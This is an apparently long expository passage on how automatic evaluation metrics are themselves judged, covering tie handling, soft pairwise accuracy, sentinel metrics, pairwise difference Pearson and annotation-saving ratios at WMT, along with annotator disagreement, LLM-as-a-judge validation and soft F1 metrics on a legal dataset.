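Ties are common between single translations, though rare between systems. In the English–German data from 2022, professional translators gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same text, mostly because both were free of errors. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that no version of Kendall's tau used at WMT gave a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie.

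Suppose people give six translations penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric A gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, while Metric B gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Metric A ranks 14 of the 15 pairs of translations correctly, including the six ties, and reverses only the last two translations. Metric B ranks nine pairs correctly and gives different penalties to the four perfect translations. But the version of tau that WMT used in 2021 and 2022 gives the two metrics almost the same score, 0.78 and 0.77. Three earlier versions give Metric B a perfect score of 1.

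A metric could also get a higher average correlation by giving equal scores to all translations of a text that was hard to judge. When every translation of a text gets the same score, the correlation for that text is zero divided by zero, and WMT's software left such texts out of the average. MaTESe, which gives many tied scores, came first on English–German in 2022 under this version of tau, but its average covered only 773 texts, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored higher, with 0.296 against 0.281.

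Deutsch and colleagues replace tau with a version of accuracy that counts ties:

accuracy = (pairs ordered correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

This gives Metric A 0.93 and Metric B 0.60. The formula alone would be unfair to metrics such as COMET, which almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so Deutsch and colleagues add tie calibration. For each metric, they try different thresholds, treat score differences up to the threshold as ties, and keep the threshold with the highest accuracy. For Metric B, treating differences of up to 1 as ties raises the accuracy from 9/15 to 10/15.

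Tie calibration also sets a minimum accuracy for every metric, equal to the share of pairs that humans rated as ties. A large enough threshold turns every pair into a tie, so even a metric with meaningless scores can reach this minimum.

### Giving credit for confidence

Pairwise accuracy treats the human preference for System 1 over System 2 (90 against 85) just like the preference for System 2 over System 3 (85 against 84), although the second difference could easily be chance. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), from Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, takes into account how certain each preference is:

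SPA = average over all system pairs of 1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

Here pₕ is a p-value from the human scores and pₘ is a p-value from the metric's scores. To calculate one, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on each item, recalculates the difference between their averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that the second is, and 0.5 means the two look equal.

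The p-values below are invented, but they fit the scores in the example:

| Pair | Human p | Metric p | Credit under PA | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 4 and each of the others | 0 | 0 | 1 each | 1 each |
| Average over six pairs | | | 0.67 | 0.72 |

SPA's main advantage over pairwise accuracy is that it separates metrics more finely. With 14 systems there are only 91 pairs, so many metrics get the same pairwise accuracy. On the 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics had 11 different pairwise accuracies and 21 different SPA values. Over six datasets, there were 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics with SPA than with pairwise accuracy. SPA's rankings also changed less when Thompson and colleagues left out some translation systems.

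WMT made SPA its official system-level measure in 2024. Lavie and colleagues calculated the 2025 results with both SPA and pairwise accuracy. No metric's score differed by more than 0.033 between the two, but SPA divided the metrics into 20 significantly different groups, compared with only 10 for pairwise accuracy.

When scarce human ratings are too noisy to separate two systems, a metric loses credit under SPA for correctly and confidently identifying the better one, because its p-value is far from the human p-value of about 0.5. Thompson and colleagues intend this, since they want metrics to match human confidence as well as human preferences. But a human p-value of 0.5 may only mean that the raters judged too few translations. With more translations, the p-values for systems that really differ move towards 0 or 1, and SPA approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy.

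### Metrics that ought to fail

A good way to check a test of metrics is to include one that can't be good. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) call these sentinel metrics in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. They trained one neural network to predict a translation's human score from the original text alone. They trained another to predict it from the translation alone, so it could judge fluency but couldn't compare the translation's meaning with the original.

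They entered both in the 2023 WMT data for Chinese–English, using Pearson's correlation at the item level. There are three common ways to calculate it. Researchers can use all translations at once, calculate one correlation for each system and average them, or calculate one for each original text and average those. The results depended heavily on this choice:

| Metric | Rank, all translations at once | Rank, grouped by system | Rank, grouped by original text |
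|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel that saw only the original | 4 | 3 | 14 (last) |
| Sentinel that saw only the translation | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompts GPT-4 to find errors) | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 12 | 4 |

The first sentinel did well because some texts are harder to translate than others. If it predicts low scores for long and complicated sentences, it will often be right, even though its only input is the original text. Grouping translations by original text removes this advantage, because the sentinel gives every translation in a group the same score.

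Some serious metrics may use the same shortcut. The scores of XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the top metrics, correlated at 0.75 with those of the sentinel that was given only the original, and at 0.65 with human scores. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored a translation of over 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of these as perfect or nearly perfect. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation with the sentinel isn't proof, since both metrics are similar neural networks trained on largely the same data.

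They recommend grouping by original text, and WMT does so in its current item-level test. Grouping is right for choosing between translations of the same text. But a publisher who wants to know which of a thousand translations need correction has to compare translations of different texts. It helps the publisher to know that a text is hard to translate, and only the ungrouped test measures whether scores are comparable across texts.

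Perrella and colleagues also built a sentinel to test tie calibration by adding random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM, which has many ties because it gives whole-number scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so a fair test should rank the noisy copy no higher than the original. But on data without human ties, the copy would come second and GEMBA-MQM second to last. Calibration can remove nearly all the copy's ties by setting its threshold close to zero, but it can't remove the ties in GEMBA-MQM's scores. Choosing the threshold on separate data doesn't solve this, because the ranking then depends on whether both sets of data have the same share of ties.

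### Giving large differences more weight

Accuracy with ties ignores how large a difference is. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose pairwise difference Pearson (PDP) to bring size back in. For every pair of translations of the same text, they take the difference between the human scores, Δh, and the difference between the metric's scores, Δm. They then calculate a single Pearson correlation over all these differences. Since they include each pair in both directions, the differences average zero and the formula simplifies to

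PDP = Σ Δm Δh / √( Σ Δm² × Σ Δh² )

Suppose people judge that two translations of one text differ by a single minor error, worth 1 point, and that two translations of another text differ by 25 points. A metric ranks the first pair in the wrong order, with a score difference of 0.1, and the second pair in the right order, with a difference of 0.7. Its pairwise accuracy is only 50%, but its PDP is 0.98 because the pair it misranks differs by only one minor error.

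The next table gives some of the ranks of 26 metrics on the English–German data from 2024:

| Metric | Pearson, grouped by text | Pearson, ungrouped | Accuracy with ties | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| BLEU | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Sentinel that saw only the translation | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Sentinel that saw only the original | 25 | 13 | 25 | 25 |

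The sentinel that saw only the translation ranked above COMET-22 under accuracy with ties but well below it under PDP. The table's underlying scores also show how much the minimum score matters, since BLEU's accuracy was 0.431 and the sentinel that saw only the original got 0.429 by predicting nothing but ties.

In the 2023 data, professional translators scored the same English–German translations three times. As a second kind of evidence, DiIanni and Deutsch treated the second and third rounds of scores as metrics. PDP ranked them first and second, while accuracy with ties ranked them fifth and eighth. If people judge translations better than software does, PDP's ranking is more believable here.

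To explain the difference, they built an artificial metric for each type of error, which detected every error of that type and nothing else. Under PDP, metrics for more serious errors tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between score and average severity, compared with 0.30 under accuracy with ties. Under accuracy with ties, metrics for more frequent errors tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between score and number of errors, compared with 0.40 under PDP. Both preferences are reasonable, since PDP suits someone who wants to avoid disastrous errors, while someone who edits nearly perfect translations may care more about frequent small ones.

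PDP also brings back the problem that Mathur and colleagues found, since one extreme score can change it a lot. DiIanni and Deutsch accept this because, when they added random noise to every score, PDP was more robust than accuracy with ties, and because researchers can find and limit extreme scores by inspecting the data.

### The choice of systems

Even a faultless meta-metric's results would depend on which systems entered the competition. MQM penalties include adequacy errors, which change the meaning, and fluency errors, such as bad grammar. If the systems differ mostly in adequacy, the human ranking will mostly reflect adequacy, and metrics sensitive to meaning will do best. With a different set of systems, metrics sensitive to fluency could do best.

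Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure this balance by comparing how much the two kinds of penalty vary between systems:

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

If there are only two systems and they differ by 6 points in adequacy and 2 in fluency, β is 36/(36 + 4), or 0.9. β differs substantially between WMT datasets, so a metric can rise or fall from one year to the next even if its quality hasn't changed.

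Nobody knows what mix of systems would be representative. Shayegh and Kazemi therefore let the user choose β, then weight the systems to reach it, keeping the weights as equal as possible. Each pair of systems counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. The chosen β must lie between the lowest and highest values for any two systems in the data. To test the method, they added known signals to real metrics, so they knew which were more sensitive to adequacy. Changing β shifted the results in the intended direction and preserved the test's agreement with the total human scores. A hospital that translates medical instructions could use this method to favor metrics that detect changes in meaning.

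### Ranking metrics by the work they save

All these meta-metrics measure agreement with people, as if the metric were going to replace them. In August 2026, Gao and colleagues proposed a different aim in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They combine a small number of human judgements with metric scores on many more items, and ask how many judgements the metric makes unnecessary. The estimated difference between two systems is

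human difference on the judged items + λ × (metric difference on the unjudged items − metric difference on the judged items)

Suppose people judge 100 items and put System 1 ahead by 2.0 points. Its lead under the metric is 3.0 points on those items but only 2.4 on 900 others, which suggests that the 100 items happened to suit System 1. The human estimate is therefore adjusted by the difference between the two metric leads, multiplied by a weight λ. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls to 2.0 + 0.5 × (2.4 − 3.0) = 1.7. If the metric is biased towards System 1, the bias affects both metric leads equally on average, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Setting λ to zero leaves only the human scores.

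The saving in human judgements depends on how closely the difference between two systems' metric scores follows the difference between their human scores from item to item. When there are many more unjudged items than judged ones, the saving is the square of the correlation between these differences. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) is the average of this square over all pairs of systems. With a ratio of 0.4, researchers need about 40% fewer judgements for the same precision. This requires a correlation of about 0.63, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%.

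The experiments used six WMT datasets. In one comparison, confidence intervals from GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, although they should have done so 95% of the time. The combined intervals came close to 95% and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone. (When people have judged very few items, the standard significance test gives too many false alarms, and a permutation test is safer.)

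PPSR is unsuitable for choosing a metric that will be used without human judgements. It squares the correlation, so a metric that consistently gives the worse translation a higher score can get an excellent PPSR. This is reasonable when human scores are available to correct the direction, but without them the metric would lead users to choose the worse translations.

### How to choose a meta-metric

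As Thompson and colleagues point out, nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics. Researchers therefore can't check a meta-metric against the right answer. They have to argue from its properties or study how it behaves on data, just as they do with the metrics themselves.

Two common criteria are discriminative power, here meaning how often a meta-metric finds significant differences between metrics, and stability, meaning how little its ranking changes on different data. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, applied both to twelve correlation measures, using 32 metrics and six datasets from translation, summarization, dialogue and other kinds of text generation. For discriminative power they averaged the p-values of all comparisons between metrics. For stability they split each dataset in half at random and compared the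 two rankings with Kendall's tau. Five of their results were:

| Measure | Average p-value (lower is better) | Agreement between halves (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, all outputs at once | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| Pearson, grouped by input | 0.128 | 0.768 |
| Kendall, grouped by input | 0.149 | 0.739 |
| Pearson, system averages | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| Kendall, system averages | 0.381 | 0.486 |

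The ungrouped correlation scores best, but it is also the measure that ranked a sentinel with no access to the translation fourth. A shortcut based on the difficulty of the input works on both halves of a dataset, so it does not reduce stability. Grouping by input removes the shortcut and scores only slightly worse on either criterion, so it is the better choice for comparing outputs for the same input.

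A meta-metric can be stable and discriminative without measuring the right thing. Ranking metrics alphabetically would be perfectly stable and would never produce a tie. In the 2026 experiments on saving annotation, Pearson's correlation between system averages found more significant differences than SPA on all six datasets, for example 355 against 306 on the English–German data from 2022. If this were the only criterion, WMT should go back to Pearson's correlation, which it abandoned because of outliers. PPSR found more than either, with 412, but its developers say this doesn't make it a replacement for measures with a different purpose.

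Tests with a known answer are more convincing. A metric that isn't given the translation should come last among metrics for comparing translations, and adding noise to a metric shouldn't improve its rank. Some of these tests still depend on a judgement about quality. If a sentinel metric is given only the translation, how low it should rank depends on how much fluency matters. A second round of human scores should come first only if the human judges agree well enough with each other.

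The remaining criterion is whether the number can be interpreted in terms of the decision at hand. Pairwise accuracy estimates how often a metric will pick the better of two systems, and PPSR estimates how much annotation it will save. SPA is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues call it a heuristic, because the p-values it uses measure neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one system is better. A team deciding which of two systems to release can use SPA to rank the candidate metrics, since SPA distinguishes better between metrics, and then report pairwise accuracy to show how often the chosen metric is likely to be right.

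## What should a metric agree with when the human judges disagree?

Testing a metric against people assumes that the human scores are worth matching. Suppose two judges rate three summaries of a medical article from 1 to 9. One cares most about accuracy and gives 9, 5 and 1. The other cares most about readability and gives 1, 5 and 9. Each summary averages 5, so the averages contain no differences for a metric to predict, although both judges have clear preferences. Two judges with identical standards could also give these scores if one misread the scale and thought 1 was best. The researcher should correct scores from a misread scale, but if the judges have different priorities, the researcher has to decide whose priorities the metric should serve.

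### Mistakes and real differences

Chew and colleagues adapt a model from survey research to separate mistakes from real differences. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), a label depends on five things:

- The interpretation of the item that people in general share.
- The annotator's own stable interpretation. One person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time, and another never does.
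- The difficulty of the item, which makes everybody less reliable.
- The annotator's lasting habits, such as missing subtle sarcasm.
- Momentary noise, such as tiredness.

The traditional approach ignores the annotator's own interpretation, so it counts every departure from the consensus as a mistake. To avoid this, researchers need annotators to review their answers. For VariErr NLI, a dataset in the 2025 LeWiDi competition, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each answer. Two months later, they judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

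Chew and colleagues compared two definitions of error on these data. When an error meant differing from the consensus, the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items. In their fitted model, the error rate was about 35% on ambiguous items and 6% on the others. But annotators mostly stood by the answers they had given on ambiguous items. When an error meant an answer that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on those items than on the others.

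Part of the ninefold difference comes from the method, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous. This affects the second result less, since an annotator can disagree with everyone else and still accept their own answer.

They also propose a way to tell which definition suits a task, by examining how often each annotator accepts each of the others' answers. If acceptance depends mainly on the item, the annotators are probably trying to measure the same thing and some items are hard. If it depends mainly on who is judging whom, the annotators have lasting differences that a consensus would hide.

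### Four ways to use divided scores

Averaging the judges works well when they share a standard and make independent mistakes. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measures of agreement, distinguishes the reliability of one rater from that of an average. If two judges' scores correlate at 0.5, the standard formula gives an average of three judges a reliability of 0.75. The highest correlation a metric can be expected to reach with the judges' scores is the square root of their reliability, so it rises from 0.71 with one judge to 0.87 with the average of three. Using three judges requires two extra judgements per item, and the average can still hide two groups with opposite preferences.

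Comparing the metric with each judge separately reveals such groups. A metric might correlate well with the judge who cares about accuracy and badly with the one who cares about readability. But each comparison uses only one person's ratings, so that person's mistakes aren't averaged out, and it needs more items to give a precise result.

A researcher can also compare the metric with the whole distribution of judgements. This keeps the most information, but it needs many judges per item, and most metrics produce a single number instead of a distribution.

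The simplest option is to keep only the cases on which people agree. This removes a lot of noise but makes the test easier, as shown by the rise in COMET's and BLEU's accuracy in the Microsoft experiment. Agreement in a small panel is also weak evidence that a case is clear. If 70% of people would say yes and 30% would say no, three people chosen at random will be unanimous 37% of the time.

### Entering people in the competition

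Comparing human judges with each other gives a baseline for metrics. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, used seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which several groups of people had judged the same translations. They treated one group's MQM scores as the truth, then ranked the other groups and the automatic metrics together by how well they agreed with those scores.

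No single person had scored a whole test set, so each human competitor was a team whose members had scored different parts of it. Proietti and colleagues kept only texts for which they could form teams with no members in common, because otherwise the test would have compared some people with themselves.

The next table shows some of the results in percent, with ranks in brackets. Competitors with the same rank don't differ significantly. The measure is soft pairwise accuracy at the system level and accuracy with ties for single translations. ESA is another scheme in which people mark errors.

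| Test set | Competitor | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2020 | Human team, MQM | 96.5 (1) | 58.9 (1) |
| | BLEURT-20 | 85.5 (2) | 51.7 (3) |
| English–German 2022 | Human team, MQM | 94.5 (1) | 55.6 (6) |
| | Another human team, MQM | 92.6 (1) | 61.1 (1) |
| | MetricX-23-QE | 94.9 (1) | 57.6 (3) |
| English–German 2023 | Human team, MQM | 93.5 (1) | 58.4 (5) |
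| | Another human team, MQM | 88.9 (2) | 46.7 (14) |
| | MetricX-23-QE | 92.1 (1) | 62.5 (1) |
| English–Spanish 2024 | Human team, ESA | 80.1 (2) | 63.8 (8) |
| | CometKiwi-XXL | 86.1 (1) | 67.2 (4) |

People using MQM consistently ranked at the top only in 2020. Later metrics often tied with them on whole systems and beat them on single translations. Proietti and colleagues found broadly the same result when they treated a different human team's judgments as the truth.

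They don't conclude that metrics judge as well as people, with good reason. Accuracy with ties puts people's whole-number penalties at a disadvantage, and under DiIanni and Deutsch's measure human scores beat every metric on the 2023 data. The English–German comparison for 2023 uses only 145 texts, and most of the human teams shared second place with BLEU at the system level, which suggests that some of the human scoring was poor.

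The translations may also have been too similar to make a hard test. The sentinel metric that was given only the translation tied with a human ESA team on whole systems and beat it on single translations. Metrics that do well on such data can still perform poorly on unfamiliar subjects, or miss errors such as the wrong gender or the wrong sense of a word.

The most basic problem is that a metric can agree with a judge for the wrong reason. Suppose two judges measure the same quality with independent errors, and their scores correlate at 0.5. Each judge then correlates with the true quality at 0.71. A metric that correlates with the true quality at 0.8, with errors independent of the judges' errors, will correlate with the first judge at 0.57. It agrees with the first judge more than the second judge does because it measures the true quality more accurately. This is why James warns against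 treating agreement between people as a ceiling for machines.

But suppose the metric correlates with true quality at only 0.6, and its errors correlate with the first judge's errors at 0.2. Its correlation with that judge is then 0.54, so it still beats the second judge, although it is worse at measuring quality. Developers train many translation metrics on earlier MQM scores, so a metric could easily learn the quirks of the scheme or even of particular raters. Proietti and colleagues cite a metric that agreed exceptionally well with the raters because its developers had optimized it to match them.

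### When more than one rating is reasonable

Many researchers now use a language model as the metric by asking it to rate the outputs of other systems. They usually validate this judge by checking how often it agrees with people who had to choose one answer per item. This format, called forced choice, loses information when someone considers two answers reasonable. The alternative is to ask each person for a response set, which is every answer they would accept.

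Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this difference can change which judge wins. Here is an invented example, in which people and two judge models say whether a reply is toxic. (A model can have percentages too, because its answers vary when researchers ask it repeatedly.)

| | Accepts only "yes" | Accepts only "no" | Accepts both | Says "yes" under forced choice | Accepts "yes" |
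|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 45% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Judge A | 30% | 45% | 25% | 55% | 55% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A accepts exactly the same answers as people do, but when it accepts both "yes" and "no" and has to choose one, it picks "yes" while people pick "no". Judge B never accepts both answers. When only one answer is allowed, Judge B matches people perfectly and Judge A is off by 25 points. But a company that wants to hide every reply that at least half of people could accept as toxic should hide this reply, and only Judge A leads to that decision.

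Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that standard validation could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. Their method compares the share of people who accept each rating with the share of model answers that accept it, and squares the difference. An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported 34% for five models that rated toxicity.

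In one task, language-model judges estimated what share of a set of summaries were fluent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the human figure. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the best reverse KL divergence on forced-choice answers, but choosing it over Claude would have added 28 percentage points to the error. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem with forced choice, because reverse KL is a poor metric anyway. On a natural language inference task, using Cohen's kappa on forced-choice answers led to the same choice of judge as testing the estimates directly.

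Guerdan and colleagues had response sets from the models but not from people, so they simulated the human ones, varying how often someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Among the models, this rate ranged from 10% to 53% in the fluency task. The best forced-choice metric was KL divergence with the human shares as its first argument. It did almost as well as metrics based on response sets until the simulated human rate reached about 20% to 30%. How much forced choice matters in practice therefore depends on this rate in people, which researchers still need to measure.

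In the simulations, just 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct the remaining forced-choice data almost completely. It is even better to remove the ambiguity beforehand, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. The correction assumes that all raters resolve ambiguity in the same way, and the framework doesn't cover scores on a continuous scale.

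### How many people is a panel of models worth?

Asking many different models might reproduce the variation in people's answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* by comparing models' votes with human vote shares on three tasks from ChaosNLI.

They convert the panel's error into the number of people whose averaged labels would have the same error. If the shares of people choosing each of three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the label of one randomly chosen person has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 0.54. Averaging the labels of m people divides this by m, so a panel of models with an error of 0.18 would be as accurate as three people.

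Together, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Adding an unlimited number of similar models would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models make many of the same errors. Between 34% and 44% of the variation in their errors remained after averaging, compared with the 3% that would remain if the errors were uncorrelated.

Adding individually weaker models that make different errors is a better remedy than choosing only the most accurate models for a panel. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest models with such models in panels of five or seven. The panel's majority vote became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and its vote shares moved closer to the human ones in all eight cases.

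Asking the same model repeatedly does not replace asking different people. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) examines how a model can give the same text different ratings. Repetition reveals this inconsistency, but not errors the model makes every time. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that using models as judges without any human scores accounts for random variation in their answers but ignores uncertainty about how good the judges are.

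### Adequacy against fluency

Judges can also agree about every error without settling whether adequacy or fluency matters more. In September 2026, Shayegh and Kazemi applied their method of reweighting translation systems to several versions of two neural metrics, MetricX and XCOMET. On Chinese–English data from 2023, the metrics changed places repeatedly as the balance moved between adequacy and fluency. On English–German data from 2024, their order stayed largely the same. The changes in weight were small. For Chinese–English, they kept the effective number of systems (one divided by the sum of the squared weights) at 14 or more out of 15. They picked these two datasets to illustrate both outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how often rankings depend this much on the balance.

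The same value of the balance parameter also affects different datasets differently, so a hospital can't just copy someone else's value. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest writing a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more accurate and the other slightly more fluent. Users pick the translation they prefer in each pair, and the researcher adjusts the balance until the test favors metrics that rank the pairs the same way. Even with the balance fixed, the rankings still change when some systems are removed at random.

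### Whose judgement counts?

High agreement between judges doesn't prove they are measuring what users need. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, found that the "experts" in studies of summarization were mostly people with experience in language technology. They classified errors in linguistic terms, which helps developers but may not reflect what the writers and readers of summaries care about.

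Even the name of a quality can be misleading. In one widely used dataset, "consistency" means that a summary reproduces all the facts accurately. In another study, judges check only whether the source supports the facts the summary states, ignoring personal and social statements. The same summary could pass one test and fail the other without any judge making a mistake.

The right answer can also depend on the reader. A summary of a medical consultation that is clear to a doctor may be useless to the patient. Dai and colleagues recommend involving real users and testing whether a summary helps them with a task, for example by measuring how much editing it needs. They also cite a study in which two kinds of metric correlated with human judgements at 0.45 to 0.59 on news, but only −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts. A metric's good result on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence that it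 will work on another.

### What "agrees with humans" can mean

Suppose 60% of people would call a reply helpful and 40% would not. Two people chosen at random would give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A metric that always labels the reply helpful agrees with a random person 60% of the time, which is more often than people agree with each other, but its output doesn't show that 40% of them disagree. A metric that randomly labels the reply helpful with 60% probability reproduces the human split, but it agrees with a random person only 52% of the time.

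The first metric is better for predicting what a typical user will say, and the second is better for simulating a varied group of users. No metric that gives one answer at a time can be best for both. If most people would accept either answer, neither metric is wrong, and a forced-choice test would wrongly penalize both. If the 40% are all patients and the 60% are all doctors, a metric for patients should output "not helpful", even though that disagrees with most people.

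Anyone who claims that a metric agrees with humans should say which people, what they were asked, and whether the metric matches their average answer, their individual answers, the distribution of their answers, or the range of answers they would accept. "It predicts the average adequacy score that three professional translators give to medical texts" is a much narrower claim than "it agrees with humans", but a hospital could act on it.

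## What did the empirical comparison on annotator disagreement find?

Kurniawan and colleagues asked practising lawyers to judge predictions of how other lawyers would classify legal problems, then checked which of six metrics agreed with those judgements. As far as they know, nobody had tested metrics for annotator disagreement this way. They conclude that a score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence and their own soft micro F1 are among the best. The experiment is too small to separate these two, and it doesn't support either consistently. Simple algebra shows more firmly that when each annotator picks a single label, soft micro F1 ranks systems exactly as Manhattan distance does. Manhattan distance is also the metric favored by the property checklist, so in this case the two approaches lead to the same ranking of systems.

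### Soft accuracy and soft micro F1

Soft accuracy measures how much a predicted distribution overlaps with the votes. Let P(i, k) be the share of annotators who chose label k for item i, and Q(i, k) the predicted share. With N items,

soft accuracy = (1/N) Σ min( P(i, k), Q(i, k) ), summing over all items and labels

For the comment that nine out of ten people found offensive, System A's prediction of (1, 0) scores 0.9 + 0 = 0.9, and System B's prediction of (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. If annotators always agree and the system is always certain, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

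Kurniawan and colleagues took the idea from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image can be part land and part water. Some researchers in that field multiply the predicted and true shares of each class instead of taking the smaller one. Kurniawan and colleagues use the minimum because multiplying would give a perfect prediction of an even split a score of only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

In a multilabel task, annotators can choose several labels for the same item, so the shares for an item need not add up to one. Soft micro F1 covers this case:

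soft micro F1 = 2 Σ min( P(i, k), Q(i, k) ) / Σ ( P(i, k) + Q(i, k) )

Suppose 80% of lawyers say a text concerns housing and 40% say it concerns a neighborhood dispute. A system that predicts 80% and 0% scores 2 × 0.8 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.8.

*Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (Harju and Mesaros, 2023) had already proposed this formula for software that detects sounds in recordings. A sound-detection competition converted soft labels to yes or no at a threshold of 50%, and had to drop six of its 17 kinds of sound because too few segments reached it. A threshold can also give a small error the worst possible score. If the vote shares for two segments are 0.55 and 0.45, and a system predicts 0.45 and 0.55, the ordinary F1 is 0 but the soft F1 is 0.90. Harju and Mesaros found that the soft score ranked three trained systems in the same order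 as KL divergence.

### The other five metrics

Besides soft micro F1, the experiment with the lawyers included these metrics:

- Hard micro F1 counts a label as present if its share is above 50%, then calculates one F1 over all the labels together.
- Hard macro F1 calculates F1 for each label separately and takes the average, so rare labels count as much as common ones.
- Soft macro F1 does the same with the soft formula.
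- The Jensen-Shannon score is 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, with base-2 logarithms, so higher is better and the maximum is 1. For multilabel data, it treats every label as a separate yes-or-no distribution.
- Entropy correlation compares the entropy of the votes with the entropy of the predictions, item by item.

Entropy correlation can give a perfect score to a system that predicts the wrong label. Suppose annotators split (0.9, 0.1) on one item and (0.5, 0.5) on another, and a system predicts (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The entropies match on both items, so the correlation is 1, even though the system favors the label that most annotators rejected on the first item. Soft accuracy is 0.2 on the first item and 1 on the second, which averages 0.6. Kurniawan and colleagues didn't use entropy correlation as a training objective because many different predictions can reach its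 maximum.

They also compared four of the metrics on simulated data. For each setting, they generated 500 random sets of votes and predictions, each with 1,000 items and 10 or 100 labels. In some settings the votes were spread almost evenly over the labels, and in others they were concentrated on a few. Soft accuracy and the Jensen-Shannon score correlated at 0.92 to 0.98. Soft accuracy's correlation with hard accuracy ranged from −0.03 to 0.73, and none of the other three metrics had a correlation above 0.17 with entropy correlation.

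The simulation drew its predictions without regard to the votes, so it shows how the metrics rank random guessers and is only weak evidence about competent systems. A model trained on real data makes predictions that resemble the votes, and the metrics may agree more or less closely on those predictions than they did in the simulation.

### The legal texts and the models

The lawyers' dataset, TAG, contains about 11,000 descriptions of legal problems by people seeking help. It comes from a collaboration with Justice Connect, an Australian organization that provides free legal assistance. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers read each text and chose one or more of 33 labels (32 areas of law and "not a legal issue"). Their agreement was 0.454, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kurniawan and colleagues treat the disagreements as legitimate because the lawyers have different specialties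 and years of experience.

The comparison covered two language models, RoBERTa (roughly 100 million parameters) and LLaMA 3 (8 billion parameters), each trained on these data with 13 methods. The simplest method trains on the majority vote. Soft labelling trains on the vote shares, and repeated labelling treats every annotator's answer as a separate training example. Other methods give each annotator a separate predictor or use one of the soft metrics as the training objective.

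### Choosing between a prediction and the real votes

In a May 2025 preprint, Kurniawan and colleagues tested each trained model on an average of 28 texts. A lawyer read a text and picked the relevant areas of law. The lawyer then saw two distributions over the areas, one predicted by the model and one made from the original lawyers' votes. Without being told which was which, the lawyer chose the more accurate one, both, or neither. A model's human score was the share of times the lawyers chose its prediction.

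The Jensen-Shannon score had the highest correlation with these human scores, at 0.692. Soft micro F1 had 0.611, and entropy correlation had −0.196, so models that did better on entropy correlation tended to get slightly lower scores from the lawyers. Kurniawan and colleagues still wrote in this version that their soft metric correlated best with human preference. That was true only of rank correlations, which ignore the size of differences. Soft micro F1 led on these by 0.379 to 0.272, but neither figure was significantly different from zero.

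The 0.692 correlation comes from only 25 points, one for each combination of language model and training method, with one left out because its entropy correlation was undefined. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.41 to 0.85, and the interval for soft micro F1 is 0.28 to 0.81. A lead of 0.08 is weak evidence that one metric is better, though the wide overlap doesn't prove that they are equally good, since both scored the same models and their errors are related.

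### Choosing between two models

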